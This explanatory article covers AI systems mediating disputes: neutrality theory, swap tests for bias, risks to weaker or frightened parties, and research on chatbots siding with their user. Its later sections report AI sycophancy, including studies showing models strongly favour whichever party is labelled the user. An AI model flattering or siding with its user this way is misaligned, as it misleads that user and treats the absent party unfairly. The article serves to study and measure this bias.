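# AI mediation of interpersonal disputes: neutrality, who speaks first, and the risk of escalation

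## What mediation is and how AI enters a dispute

In mediation, a third person helps the two sides of a dispute talk and look for an agreement, but has no power to decide the matter for them. In AI mediation, an AI system does some or all of that work. Today the system is usually built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People often use the term loosely to include cases where one person describes a quarrel to a chatbot and asks what to do, without the other side knowing.

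Consulting a chatbot alone is already common. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of US adult internet users had used a chatbot for some social, emotional or personal purpose in the past six months. Of these "AI companion users", 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, which is about one in seven US adult internet users. Within the same group, 29% had talked to AI about problems in their personal relationships and 26% about problems in their work relationships. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined roughly 639,000 conversations with the company's model, Claude. About 6% sought guidance on what the person should do in their own life, and 12% of those concerned relationships, which is under 1% of all the conversations. Quarrels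 with a boss or a landlord were probably counted under career or legal questions instead.

### What a mediator may and may not do

*LLMediator* (2023), Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef's paper about an early prototype, contains a small invented case that helps show how mediation differs from related processes. A tenant, Jane, says she told her landlord, John, about a water leak five weeks ago and got no response. John says nobody told him. Jane wants the repair done and damages paid.

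A judge hearing this case would probably have to decide whether Jane gave notice, and the judgment would bind both her and John. An arbitrator does much the same job in private, for parties who have agreed to accept the ruling. A mediator has no such power, and the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *International commercial mediation* uses this contrast to explain mediation. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Convention on International Settlement Agreements Resulting from Mediation* (2019) includes this limit in its definition of mediation, which describes the mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". The treaty deals with cross-border commercial settlements and excludes consumer, family and employment disputes, so it would not apply to Jane and John, but its definition fits their case.

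The parties keep the power to decide. Under the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution wrote together, each party makes "free and informed choices as to process and outcome". Jane and John can help choose the mediator and shape how the talks run, and either can leave at any stage. The mediator may not undermine that freedom to improve a settlement rate or because a court wants the case closed. A mediator who cannot be impartial must withdraw.

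Because the parties decide the outcome themselves, they can agree on things a judge would be unlikely to order. John might agree to fix the leak by Friday and take something off next month's rent. Jane might promise to request repairs by email. A mediator can often help them settle even if they never agree about what happened five weeks ago.

Mediation is easier to confuse with personal advice. A friend or lawyer whom Jane consults works for her and will ask what is best for her. The American Bar Association's *A Lawyer's Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications* (2025), an ethics opinion for lawyers who act as mediators, explains that a mediator represents neither party and must say so to any party without a lawyer. The mediator may give general information about the law and even predict how a court would probably rule. But the mediator should not tell Jane that an offer is in her best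 interest, or imply that her probable loss in court makes it so.

The same opinion holds mediators to a stricter standard of honesty than negotiators. A lawyer bargaining for John may understate how much John would pay, since everyone expects some bluffing from the other side. A mediator breaks the rules by telling Jane that an offer is the best John will make while knowing this is false, because Jane has no reason to be on her guard against a neutral. The opinion governs only lawyers, but Norman Feit, in the American Arbitration Association's *Avoiding Misleading Mediator Communications*, advises anyone who offers mediation to read it closely. Chatbots make it easy to fall into the confusion the opinion warns about, since the same program can advise Jane and, an hour later, mediate between her and John in the same obliging tone.

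### Four roles for an AI system

Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin, early writers on online dispute resolution, called technology the "fourth party" to a dispute. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy explain in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* that the fourth party may support the human third party or replace it, and that the disputants may also bring their own AI tools. Much of the difference between these roles is in what the AI system can read.

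A private adviser is an AI system that one party consults alone about a dispute. If Jane describes the dispute to a chatbot, the system receives her account in her words. John's denial appears only if she mentions it, perhaps as "he's pretending he never got my message". The lease, the message and anything John might say about his inbox are missing unless she pastes them in. Anthropic says its model has trouble staying neutral in conversations about relationships partly because it has only one side of the story. John can consult a chatbot too, but each conversation is then based on one party's account, and no information passes between them.

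Some tools in this role look more official than a chat window, such as the AI Resolution Simulator that the American Arbitration Association launched in March 2026. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine*, simulators of this type generally serve a single party, who submits materials and receives a non-binding simulated decision. The decision reads like an arbitrator's ruling but is based only on what that party chose to submit.

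An agent of one party also works for one side, but it talks to the other. Suppose John lets many flats and has a chatbot answer his tenants. It might have access to the repair log, Jane's earlier messages and John's instructions about what to concede. It could have better records of whether she reported the leak than anyone else in the dispute, but it still works for John. If Jane takes it for a neutral helpdesk, she is trusting a statement she would otherwise discount, which is the situation that worried the American Bar Association.

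A shared mediator hears both parties and tries to help them agree, but has no power to decide. In the leak dispute, it receives Jane's claim and then John's denial. When Westermann and colleagues gave this dispute to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, it replied that there might have been a misunderstanding. It asked Jane when and how she had informed John, and asked John whether he might have missed the message. This is a competent opening that blames nobody. Either party could still quibble with it, because Jane has to produce details and John is asked a question that partly assumes the message existed.

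Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, split the shared mediator's work into two tasks. Judgment means assessing how fair and how heated a conversation is, and steering means writing messages that calm it and move it towards a resolution. They study flame wars between strangers online, but the split also applies to the disputes discussed here. The reply to Jane and John is nearly all steering, though it reflects some judgment about who needs to explain what.

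In the fourth role, the AI system assists a human mediator. It reads whatever the mediator passes on, which may be both accounts or only a summary, and the parties may never see its output. *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, says that most current AI mediation takes this form and describes an example from a lease dispute. A landlord wanted $550,000 from the guarantor of a lease, who would pay no more than $120,000. When talks stalled, the mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it recommended $275,000. Sankary kept the number to himself and asked both sides whether they would accept it, unseen, if they could not agree. They said yes, resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000.

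This is only one case, and ChatGPT's figure seems to have worked mainly because neither side wanted to be stuck with it. If the bargaining had failed, the parties would have been committed to that figure, which is much closer to arbitration than to mediation, even if they had consented to it. The Virginia Judicial System's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* tells mediators to disclose the technology they use, obtain every party's informed consent and let anyone who is uncomfortable opt out of the mediation.

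### LLMediator, an early prototype

Online dispute resolution developed around internet commerce in the mid-1990s, long before language models, and eBay built one of the first large systems. Westermann and colleagues report that PARLe, a later platform for consumer disputes in Quebec, settles 70% of its cases, 45% while the parties are still negotiating by themselves and 25% in mediation. In June 2023 they presented LLMediator, which put GPT-4 inside a similar chat window.

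The first of its three features reworded angry messages before they were sent. In one example, the writer of a message about a leak swore, complained of having reported it weeks ago and threatened to go to court. The reworded version was a polite reminder that the writer had raised the leak a few weeks earlier and hoped to find a solution "before considering legal action". It kept the claim of having given notice but made the threat much weaker. The model had been instructed to preserve the content of the message, and it is arguable whether it did. The sender could choose the original, the new version or an edited one.

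The second feature drafted messages for a human mediator, who could edit or discard them. The third sent the model's reply straight to the parties when one of them asked for it, and the researchers presented this as purely experimental. Both used the same short prompt, which instructed the model to act as a mediator, guide the parties towards a settlement acceptable to both, remain neutral and take nobody's side. The model received the ten latest messages along with the prompt, so in a long quarrel it would eventually no longer see the opening accounts.

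The instruction to stay neutral did not always work. In a dispute over a camera that broke in the post, the human mediator wanted a draft asking both parties about the camera's model, value and condition. The draft included those questions, but only after a statement to John, the seller, that how the item was packaged was partly responsible. Westermann and colleagues note that this could look like taking a side, and they give it as a reason for having a person check each message.

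LLMediator is now dated. It used GPT-4, which is several generations old, and the researchers tested it on fictitious disputes and evaluated its output by reading it themselves. Later studies tested such systems with people. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared an AI mediator with novice human mediators and with no mediator. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested an AI system that prepares people for a conflict with a roommate before the two sides meet.

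### How a dispute reaches a language model

A language model takes in text and continues it piece by piece, with no separate channel for each speaker. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that, for one such model, software encodes a conversation of many turns into a single sequence, and developers must decide how the sequence shows who is speaking. Developers usually identify the speaker with reserved markers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists one that opens the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's.

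*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) sets out a scheme in which every message has exactly one role. The system role holds the developer's instructions, the assistant role holds the model's own earlier output, and a tool role holds results from other software. The user role holds input from outside, and there is no separate role for the other party in a dispute.

When Jane consults an AI as a private adviser, she is the user and John is someone she describes. An AI that mediates between them needs a workaround, such as putting both people's messages under the user role and labeling each with the sender's name. One account will still come before the other in the sequence, and a careless design may make one party look like the user and the other like someone the user is talking about.

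After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers commonly tune it on people's ratings. People compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how this process can strengthen sycophancy, the habit of affirming the user's stance even where facts or sound judgment point the other way. If raters favour answers that go along with the user's premise, the second model learns to score agreement highly, and the chatbot is trained to agree more. Disputes add a further difficulty, because a rater who reads Jane's conversation has only Jane's side to go on, just as the chatbot does.

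It is unsettled how much the ratings are to blame. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human ratings and found little support for the idea that raters simply like agreement. Raters' preference for validating answers depended on what the user had claimed and whether the claim was valid. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training and did not find the ratings stage mainly responsible on any of its measures. In one comparison of two models, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, most of the increase in sycophancy came before that stage, which left SmolLM3's score unchanged and raised Tülu 3's by 7.2 percentage points. Training on ratings does reward answers that people like, so it is reasonable to suspect it, but it is probably only part of why a chatbot might side with Jane.

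### Three questions about Jane and John

The first question about any of these systems is whether it is even-handed. For a shared mediator, this means neutrality, or favouring neither party in how it treats them or in the result it steers towards. A private adviser talks with only one party, so equal treatment does not apply, but it can still be fair or unfair to John. Being fair could include, for instance, taking into account that he might have a different story.

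Jane may also gain an advantage because she is the one asking the AI, or because her account comes before John's in the text. She could have either advantage without the other. If John opened the conversation and pasted Jane's complaint above his own reply, he would be the user, but her account would still come first.

The last question is whether the dispute eases or escalates. After talking to the chatbot, Jane will eventually write to John. She may ask when he can come and look at the leak, or she may tell him that the chatbot has confirmed he is in the wrong. His reply will depend on which message she sends.

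## What neutrality means and where equal treatment fails

If Jane and John take their dispute over the leak to a shared mediator, both will want it to be neutral, but they may mean different things by that. John might worry about who pays for the system. Jane might worry that it will cut her short, or press her to settle for half of what she thinks John owes her. People use "neutral" to mean at least four different things, and a mediator can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

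### Four things called neutrality

Neutrality can mean having no stake in the result. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality* (Mayer, 2012) gives the example of a mediator in a dispute over a dismissal who may get the employee's job if the dismissal goes through. A less obvious case is a mediator who often works with the large law firm on one side and will probably never meet the small firm on the other side again. The mediator could lose future work by annoying the large firm. An AI system has no career to protect, but the company behind it has customers. If John's letting agency subscribes to a mediation service and Jane uses it once, the company has a similar reason to keep John happy.

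A mediator with nothing to gain may still prefer one outcome. *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?* (Stulberg, 2012) distinguishes having such a preference from treating people impartially, which means applying the same rules in the same way to everyone in the same position. Stulberg's example is a tenant who withholds two months' rent because her landlord painted the walls white instead of the dark blue she says they agreed on. In most US jurisdictions, that is no defence. A mediator who tells her that she has no case and should work out a payment plan is impartial, because the mediator would tell any other tenant with the same complaint the same thing.

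But this mediator has already decided how the dispute should end. Without that push, the landlord might have forgiven the arrears and let the tenant buy blue paint, in exchange for the right to repaint at the tenant's expense six months before the lease ends. Stulberg would call the mediator impartial but not neutral.

Equidistance means staying equally close to each party, including by supporting each in turn. A mediator might talk to Jane alone, sympathise with her and help her put her claim into words, then do the same for John. Someone who saw only the session with Jane would think the mediator had taken her side.

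The last meaning is a balanced outcome, in which each party gets about as much as the other. Outsiders may judge a mediator this way because they see only the settlement, but it is a poor guide. If John owes Jane $400 and offers nothing, a $200 settlement looks balanced but costs her half of what he owes. A mediator who always aims for the middle also rewards whichever party opens with the more extreme demand.

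Neutrality, in the sense of favouring neither party, means having no stake in the dispute, wanting no particular result and treating the parties alike. It does not require a balanced outcome. Researchers have disagreed about whether it requires equidistance, which means keeping the same distance from each party.

### The quarrel over equidistance

Janet Rifkin studied neutrality among human mediators before she and Ethan Katsh called technology the "fourth party". In the early 1990s, Rifkin, Millen and Sara Cobb argued that neutrality consists of impartiality and equidistance, and that the two contradict each other. *Practice and Paradox*, a related article by Cobb and Rifkin (1991), drew on interviews with 15 mediators from a project that also recorded more than 30 community mediation sessions.

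In this account, impartiality is a state of mind in which the mediator keeps personal feelings, values and aims out of the dispute. Equidistance means acting in a way that stays equally close to both parties. Suppose Jane says little and John talks easily. To stay equally close to both, the mediator has to draw Jane out and make sure her interests come up, and so ends up speaking for her, which is hard to reconcile with having no agenda. If the mediator holds back instead, John keeps his advantage. Impartiality is also difficult in itself, because some biases are unconscious and mediators cannot easily guard against biases they are unaware of.

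Feer (1992), in *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, replied that the contradiction comes from defining neutrality to include equidistance. Feer argued that neutrality requires impartiality but not equidistance. Feer still strongly supported the larger aim of explaining neutrality carefully and finding better ways for mediators to communicate.

Feer is probably right that a mediator can give the parties unequal support without favouring either. But redefining neutrality does not help a mediator who has a silent Jane and a fluent John in the room and must either help Jane or leave her to struggle. Gaffney, in *Impartiality and Neutrality in Mediation*, discusses the same risk that supporting a weaker party poses to neutrality, and offers "multi partial" as another name for the mediator's position. The term describes equidistance fairly well but does not specify how much support each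 party should get.

### Whether a mediator should be neutral at all

Stulberg holds that a mediator must be neutral about the result and that a person can do this. The argument starts from the mediator that two parties to a dispute, Jane and John, would choose. Jane would like one who takes her side and persuades John, but she knows he would never accept that, just as she would never accept a mediator who took his side. So each settles for someone who will not work against them from the start. Impartiality alone does not guarantee this, because the rules a mediator applies evenly may themselves be unfair to one party.

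The next step borrows from the philosopher John Rawls. Sometimes people know what a fair result is before they choose a procedure. Two children should get equal slices of cake, so one cuts and the other chooses. In other cases no separate standard exists, and a result is fair because a fair procedure produced it, which Rawls called pure procedural justice. Stulberg thinks mediation can work like this if it meets six conditions:

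- Each party can make a free choice.
- Nobody permanently gives up a fundamental freedom.
- The parties could, in principle, make their terms public.
- The people whom the result affects can take part and raise what matters to them.
- The parties have some way of getting adequate information.
- People with deeply different values can use the process without first changing their views.

If all six hold, whatever the parties agree to is just, and a mediator who steers them to a better answer is overriding them. In Stulberg's view, a neutral mediator should still know something about the subject, and may question a party hard, suggest options and ask why a legal guideline should not apply.

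Lawrence Susskind, who wrote about environmental disputes, has disagreed with Stulberg since 1981. In Mayer's summary, Susskind makes the mediator responsible for ensuring that the outcome is fair and stable and sets a good precedent. This view is attractive in talks over where to put a waste facility, for example, because the parties may happily agree on a site that burdens people who are not at the table. On a 2011 panel with Stulberg, published as *Core Values of Dispute Resolution*, Susskind named four marks of a good outcome: the parties see it as fair, they reached it efficiently, it is stable, and it is wise. Stulberg accepts all of these except wisdom, because a mediator whose job is to secure a wise result cannot be neutral about the result.

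Stulberg and Susskind disagree about whether a mediator may hold the parties to a standard they have not accepted, but they may differ less in practice than they seem to. Stulberg's conditions already rule out many bad agreements, including those made by people who did not know what they were giving up. A mediator who enforced those conditions strictly would do much of what Susskind asks.

Mayer thinks both are mistaken about what mediators can do. Mediators cannot guarantee a fair outcome, and they cannot avoid influencing it. Stopping one party from dominating helps the weaker party, and doing nothing often helps the stronger one. A mediator who likes one party may also try so hard to be fair that they favour the other. Mayer concludes that neutrality makes most sense as an aspiration. Gerami (2009), in *Bridging the Theory-and-Practice Gap*, adds that mediators start to judge the two accounts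 just by listening to them, and that those judgments affect their later suggestions. Mediators also build their reputations on settlements, so they have a reason to press for one. An AI service that advertised its settlement rate would have the same incentive.

A further objection comes from research on implicit bias, meaning associations that affect people's judgments without their noticing. Izumi (2010), in *Implicit Bias and the Illusion of Mediator Neutrality*, describes presenting a troubling mediation to a group of academics in the field. One thought the mediators were unskilled, another blamed time pressure, and a third supposed that the mediators had found one party more believable, and allowed that race could affect who seems credible. None of the three saw a problem with neutrality. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how easily experts can explain a possible bias as something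 else.

Burns (2008), in *Thinking About Fairness & Achieving Balance in Mediation*, advises mediators to assume that they favour members of their own group. Burns doubts that neutrality is a realistic goal and suggests balance or even-handedness instead. The scholar Mulcahy goes further, proposing that mediators openly acknowledge their biases instead of feigning impartiality, as reported in Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Is Mediator Neutrality Holding Us Back in Conflict Resolution* (2025). *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality* suggests that the standard of neutrality may make existing inequalities worse, and argues for debating partiality as an ethical standard.

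Most of these objections show that nobody is perfectly neutral, but some mediators could still be much more neutral than others. It is hard to tell which human mediators are more neutral because nobody can rerun a mediation with the parties swapped and everyone's memory erased. It is easy to run this test on a language model.

A language model can't be assumed to be free of bias. Hale and Gratch point out that these models learn from human text, which contains many human biases, and that bias would prevent an AI mediator from being neutral. They also warn that a model may take an overly Western perspective, which could worsen disputes between people from different cultures.

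### Testing a machine by swapping the parties

A swap test gives a model the same dispute at least twice, changing one feature that should not matter, and checks whether the answer changes. Each run starts in a new conversation so the model cannot see its earlier answers.

In an order swap, the tester switches the order of the two accounts without changing their wording. In a role swap, the tester changes which party is the user. For a private adviser, this means that John, rather than Jane, consults the chatbot. For a shared mediator, it could mean changing who opened the conversation or whose messages appear under the user role.

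In a role swap, "My landlord ignored my message" has to become something like "my tenant says I ignored her message", and the tester can easily weaken one account while changing the pronouns. The tester would then be measuring a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by how someone describes the dispute. Testers can limit this by fixing both accounts in advance, attaching the parties' names and changing only a line that identifies the user.

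An identity swap changes the parties' names, gender, race or other personal characteristics but not their conduct. For instance, the tenant becomes John and the landlord becomes Jane, but the tenant still reports the leak and the landlord still denies hearing about it.

In an invented example, a tester runs the leak dispute many times in each of four arrangements and records the share of runs in which the model favours Jane, the tenant.

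| | Jane's account comes first | Jane's account comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Jane is the user | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Jane is not the user | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The role effect is the difference between the two rows in each column. Being the user raises support for Jane from 0.50 to 0.80 when her account comes first and from 0.40 to 0.70 when it comes second, so the role effect is 0.30. The order effect is the difference between the two columns in each row. Coming first raises support for her from 0.70 to 0.80 when she is the user and from 0.40 to 0.50 when she is not, so the order effect is 0.10. A negative order effect would have meant that the later account had the advantage.

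Comparing only the top left cell with the bottom right one overstates the model's bias towards its user. Support falls by 0.40, from 0.80 to 0.40, but a quarter of that drop comes from the order of the accounts. The two effects are easy to confuse because someone who consults a chatbot alone is usually both the user and the first to tell the story.

Real data would be less tidy than this example. Coming first might help Jane a great deal when she is the user and not at all when she isn't. A single average for the order effect would then be misleading, so the tester should report all four numbers.

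Chance can also affect the result, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. With 20 runs in each arrangement, the standard error of the order effect (roughly, how much the estimate varies by chance) would be about 0.10, as large as the effect itself. With 100 runs, it would be a little under 0.05, and chance would be a less likely explanation for the effect. That result would still apply to only one dispute about a leak, so a useful test needs many disputes as well as many runs.

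### What a model can pass and still get wrong

A model that gives Jane 0.50 in every arrangement passes the order swap and the role swap. So does a model that gives her 0.95 every time because it always favors the tenant's account. The second model also passes the identity swap, because exchanging the names doesn't change which account is the tenant's. If Jane never sent the message, the second model gives the same wrong answer in every run.

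Swap tests compare a model's answers with one another, not with the facts. The four numbers in the table average 0.60, but that isn't necessarily the unbiased answer. Without the role and order effects, the model could answer 0.60, 0.90 or 0.20, and the evidence about the leak would determine which was best.

Testers therefore need disputes where they know what happened. They can also change a fact that should affect the answer. If they add a phone record showing that John opened Jane's message, the model's support for Jane should rise, and if the record shows that she sent it to the wrong number, that support should fall. A model that gives the same answer in both cases isn't using the evidence, even if it looks even-handed.

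Failing a swap test does not always show unfairness either. A private adviser will naturally discuss Jane's options when she asks and John's when he asks. Advice on requesting a repair should differ from advice on answering that request, but the model's view of what probably happened and who owes what should stay the same. A tester who equates helping the user with agreeing with them may report a bias that doesn't exist.

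### When one party is right

Suppose Jane produces a read receipt from five weeks ago, and John still says that nobody told him. A shared mediator that treated the two statements alike might reply, as GPT-4 did in LLMediator, that there may have been a misunderstanding. That reply was sensible when neither party had offered any proof, but now it would be false balance, meaning that the mediator presents two claims as equally supported when they are not. It would put Jane at a disadvantage, because the talks would start by assuming that she should concede something on a point she has more or less proved.

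The mediator still has no authority to rule against John, but it can ask him how he explains the receipt, which is the kind of question Stulberg would allow. John may have an answer, perhaps that an employee was using the phone that week. The mediator should be just as ready to ask Jane about a record that contradicts her. Holding both parties to the same standard may mean that one faces much harder questioning than the other, but it seems a better form of equal treatment than asking each the same number of awkward questions.

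A model can also make the opposite mistake of assigning fault, as LLMediator did when its draft partly blamed the seller's packaging for the broken camera. A model that overcorrects for false balance could do this more confidently. Asking about the evidence is safer than announcing a finding, and it leaves the parties free to settle for reasons unrelated to who was right. For example, John might pay because he wants a good tenant to stay.

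### When one party has lawyers

Stulberg describes a tenant who accepts the return of her disputed deposit without knowing that the law entitles her to three times the damages. If an AI mediator handled this dispute and the landlord had lawyers, it could ask both sides whether they accept the offer, and both would say yes. The mediator would have used the same words with each party and would pass any of the swap tests, but the tenant would have lost a good deal of money because she didn't know what to ask for.

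This agreement probably fails Stulberg's condition about information, but the condition requires only "some avenue" for getting information, and a link to a government website might count. A better mediator would explain the rule on deposits to both parties before either accepted anything. The landlord's lawyers already know the rule, so only the tenant would learn something from this. That fits Mayer's view that all interventions help some parties more than others.

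The mediator can't tell the tenant that she could do better and should reject the offer, because it would then be her adviser and the landlord would no longer have a mediator. Mayer also suggests that mediation may keep a weaker party away from a source of power that would help her more. For this tenant that could be a court or a tenants' organisation, so the mediator should probably suggest that both sides take independent advice before they sign.

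Support for a weaker party can also go badly wrong. *Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002) analyses line by line a hearing in which it did. The hearing was one of 30 mediation sessions that researchers had videotaped, and in it a party accused the mediator of bias to her face, which researchers rarely see. Sheila claimed she had lent Doreen $250 and a CD player and never got them back. Doreen denied having either and said Sheila was trying to get back into her life.

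Sheila fidgeted, avoided eye contact and spoke in a flat voice, while Doreen was calm and fluent. Garcia and colleagues infer that the mediator, an experienced professional, saw Sheila as the weaker party and tried to help her. The mediator first asked Sheila what had been going on, then invited Doreen to "respond" and explain what had happened "as she sees it". The mediator also asked Sheila helpful questions and Doreen sceptical ones. After both had finished, the mediator asked Sheila whether she had anything else to add, and Doreen whether she had anything *new*.

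The mediator also said that things must be difficult for Sheila. Doreen eventually asked why Sheila's stress deserved comment and hers did not. The mediator denied taking sides, the exchange turned into an argument, and the mediator ended the hearing.

This is a single case, and the researchers were trying to explain why Doreen saw bias, not to settle whether the mediator was biased. Their explanation is plausible but hard to isolate, because Sheila, the apparently weaker party, had also brought the complaint and spoken first, and first stories tend to set the terms of a mediation. Any of these could have drawn the mediator towards her. A tester could have an AI mediator hear the same dispute again with Doreen speaking first. The tester could then count the sceptical phrases and expressions of sympathy each woman received, because scoring only the final recommendation would miss nearly everything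 that upset Doreen.

An AI that followed a fixed script would have avoided the lopsided invitations. It might also have left Sheila unable to get her story out, and Garcia and colleagues explicitly reject identical treatment for this reason. They suggest letting each party make a short statement before either tells the full story, and explaining at the start that the mediator may help people in different ways. Doreen could then have objected, or said that she needed help too. An AI mediator could easily adopt both suggestions, but it would have trouble knowing who needs help. A text chat would hide Sheila's fidgeting and flat voice, and someone who types short messages may be confused, angry or just busy.

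### When one party is afraid

The hardest case for equal treatment is a couple in which one partner fears the other. In *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation* (1997), Sara Cobb returned to her recordings of 30 community mediation sessions, made in 1990 at five centres in New England, to see what happens when someone describes violence in a session. Courts had sent 26 of the cases. A restraining order was already in place in half of the cases that involved violence.

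Cobb looked for stories in which the speaker described pain through some weapon or wound, described having no voice, and described trying to make the pain stop. Cobb then asked whether each story was still a claim about rights at the end of the session or had become a statement of needs. A right places an obligation on the other person, as when a woman says a man had no business entering her house. A need is something the speaker would like, and the other person can bargain over it. Cobb calls the move from rights to needs the "domestication" of violence.

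In one case, a mother had obtained a restraining order against a 15-year-old boy and said he had broken into her house at midnight to see her daughter. She told the mediators that the school, the police and the boy's parents had not listened to her. By the end, the discussion was about the $32.34 cost of repairing the window screen he had damaged. The mediators never took up any part of her story except the request for damages.

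Cobb found this kind of shift in about 80% of the sessions that included stories of violence. The account kept its force in only four sessions, and three of those ended with an apology. In one of them, a man who had assaulted a doctor had to apologise and pay the medical bills or face charges.

Cobb's definition of violence is very wide, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that mediators ignored 80% of assaults. Her list of "weapons" includes a pizza and dirty laundry, and one of the recast accounts came from a teenager whose parents set a strict bedtime. The counts are also slightly unclear. The article says in one place that "18 out of 22" cases contained violence stories, but elsewhere implies that 22 did and 18 of those were recast. Cobb also thought that training had probably improved since 1990. The study does show well how mediators can recast violence without siding with an aggressor,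 just by following their ordinary method of avoiding blame and looking for needs on both sides.

Language models would be very good at this method. LLMediator's rewording feature turned an angry threat of court action into a polite reminder, which is helpful when the dispute is about a leak. The same feature could turn "he is not allowed to track my phone" into "I would like us to agree on how we share our locations", which makes her freedom from tracking something to negotiate. A shared mediator that treated the partners alike might then propose that she share her location on weekdays only. The outcome would look balanced because each partner gives something up.

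*Same violence, different answer* (2026) describes coercive control as one partner monitoring the other, isolating her and imposing rules on her, so that she gradually loses the freedom to act as she chooses. A person in this position may agree to nearly anything in a joint session because she fears what will happen afterwards. Her agreement then fails Stulberg's condition of free choice, and adjusting speaking time cannot fix that. The mediator has to find out about the fear before the session and be prepared not to mediate. Mayer counts screening for domestic violence among the safeguards that make mediation defensible.

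An AI could make the procedure equal by asking both partners the same screening questions. But it would have to ask them separately, keep their answers out of the joint conversation and be able to end the process without revealing why. This is difficult for a system that reads everything as one sequence of text, and harder if one partner is looking over the other's shoulder or has her password. A remark such as "I cannot continue because of safety concerns" could put her in danger.

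There seems to be no published test of whether an AI mediator can screen for abuse or coercion. The nearest evidence concerns assistants that answer one person. *Same violence, different answer* cites an expert review of four models, two of them built for partner violence, on questions about abuse through phones and online accounts. The experts rated most of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, and 60% lacked critical safety warnings. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) addresses the possibility that a model's ability to detect such violence may depend on gender. Swapping the parties' identities could reveal such a difference in a mediator too, but a model that missed the abuse of men and women equally often would pass.

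A private adviser avoids the dangers of a joint session but has problems of its own. *Same violence, different answer* gives the example of a woman whose partner demands constant access to her location. She has stopped arguing with him and asks an AI assistant to write the letter he is waiting for, apologising for refusing, accepting the blame and promising to keep her location on. An assistant that only did what its user asked would write a good letter, and her partner would get everything he had demanded. It would do better to ask her first whether she wants to share her location and what she thinks would happen if she said no.

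## Does the model side with the person who asks?

Suppose Jane describes the leak to a chatbot and asks whether John owes her money, and the chatbot says yes. It may have agreed because she was the one asking. User-side bias is a model's tendency to favour a position because the user holds it. Showing this bias requires swapping the roles, because in a single conversation the chatbot could have said yes for other reasons.

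Jane may simply be right, or right on the facts she gave. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) avoids this problem by using factual questions, which have a correct answer, and presenting each one as a bet, either between the user and a friend or between two of the user's friends. Few quarrels have a correct answer, so researchers who study disputes mostly rely on swap tests. Jane may also have benefited from an order effect, since her account came first.

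Warmth is also easily mistaken for agreement. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 500 scenarios for simulated conversations, scores the two separately. In its running example, a team lead is frustrated about a colleague's missed deadline, suspects it was deliberate and wants help with a complaint. A model can acknowledge the frustration and still point out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the team lead then writes "I need you to take my side", with no new evidence, and the model starts calling the delay deliberate, it has given in. *FIGS* also counts it as a failure if the model refuses to change its answer after the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits the delay was deliberate.

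### Sixty disputes told from both sides

The cleanest measurement of user-side bias in disputes comes from Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They built 60 two-party disputes over matters such as an overhanging tree, a loan, an inheritance and child custody. Each dispute has one set of facts and an account of them from each party's point of view. The model always received both accounts in full, one labelled "my side" and the other "their side", and had to say which side it would take in a single word, "You" or "Them".

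Christian and Mazor varied which person was labelled the user and whose account came first, so each dispute appeared in four versions, for a total of 240 prompts. In one version, the user is a roommate who washes up straight after dinner, and the other party is the one who leaves dishes to soak. In another, the labels are swapped. Both accounts use "I" throughout, so swapping the labels requires no rewording that could weaken one of them.

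Christian and Mazor report the results in logits. Before a language model produces a word, it gives a score, called a logit, to every word that could come next. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds of one word against the other. A difference of zero means even odds, and each increase of one in the difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

For each dispute, let *s*(me) be the logit for siding with party A minus the logit for siding with party B when A is the user. Let *s*(them) be the same difference when B is the user. The bias toward the user is *s*(me) − *s*(them), which is zero if it makes no difference which party is the user. On average, it was 9.34 logits for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba.

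These biases are very large. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise find a dispute evenly balanced, a bias of 9.34 logits would put A ahead by 4.67 when A is labeled the user and behind by 4.67 when A is labeled the other party. Changing only the label would lower the probability of siding with A from about 99% to about 1%. The average bias doesn't show what share of verdicts changed, though. If GPT-4.1 preferred A by 12 logits on the merits, A would still win under both labels with the same bias.

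Qwen2.5 favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average but favoured the other party in a minority of cases. Christian and Mazor warn against letting these cases cancel out, because wrongly backing one user does not help another whom the model wrongly opposes.

One weakness of the test is that it requires a one-word answer. A model that tends to answer "You" rather than "Them", whatever the question, would look biased towards its user, and swapping the labels wouldn't correct for this. This may inflate the figures, although it can't explain why GPT-4.1 sometimes leaned against the user. People who want advice also rarely ask for a one-word answer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), 21% of open-ended replies to moral dilemmas gave no verdict, compared with 2% or less in two formats where models were asked for one.

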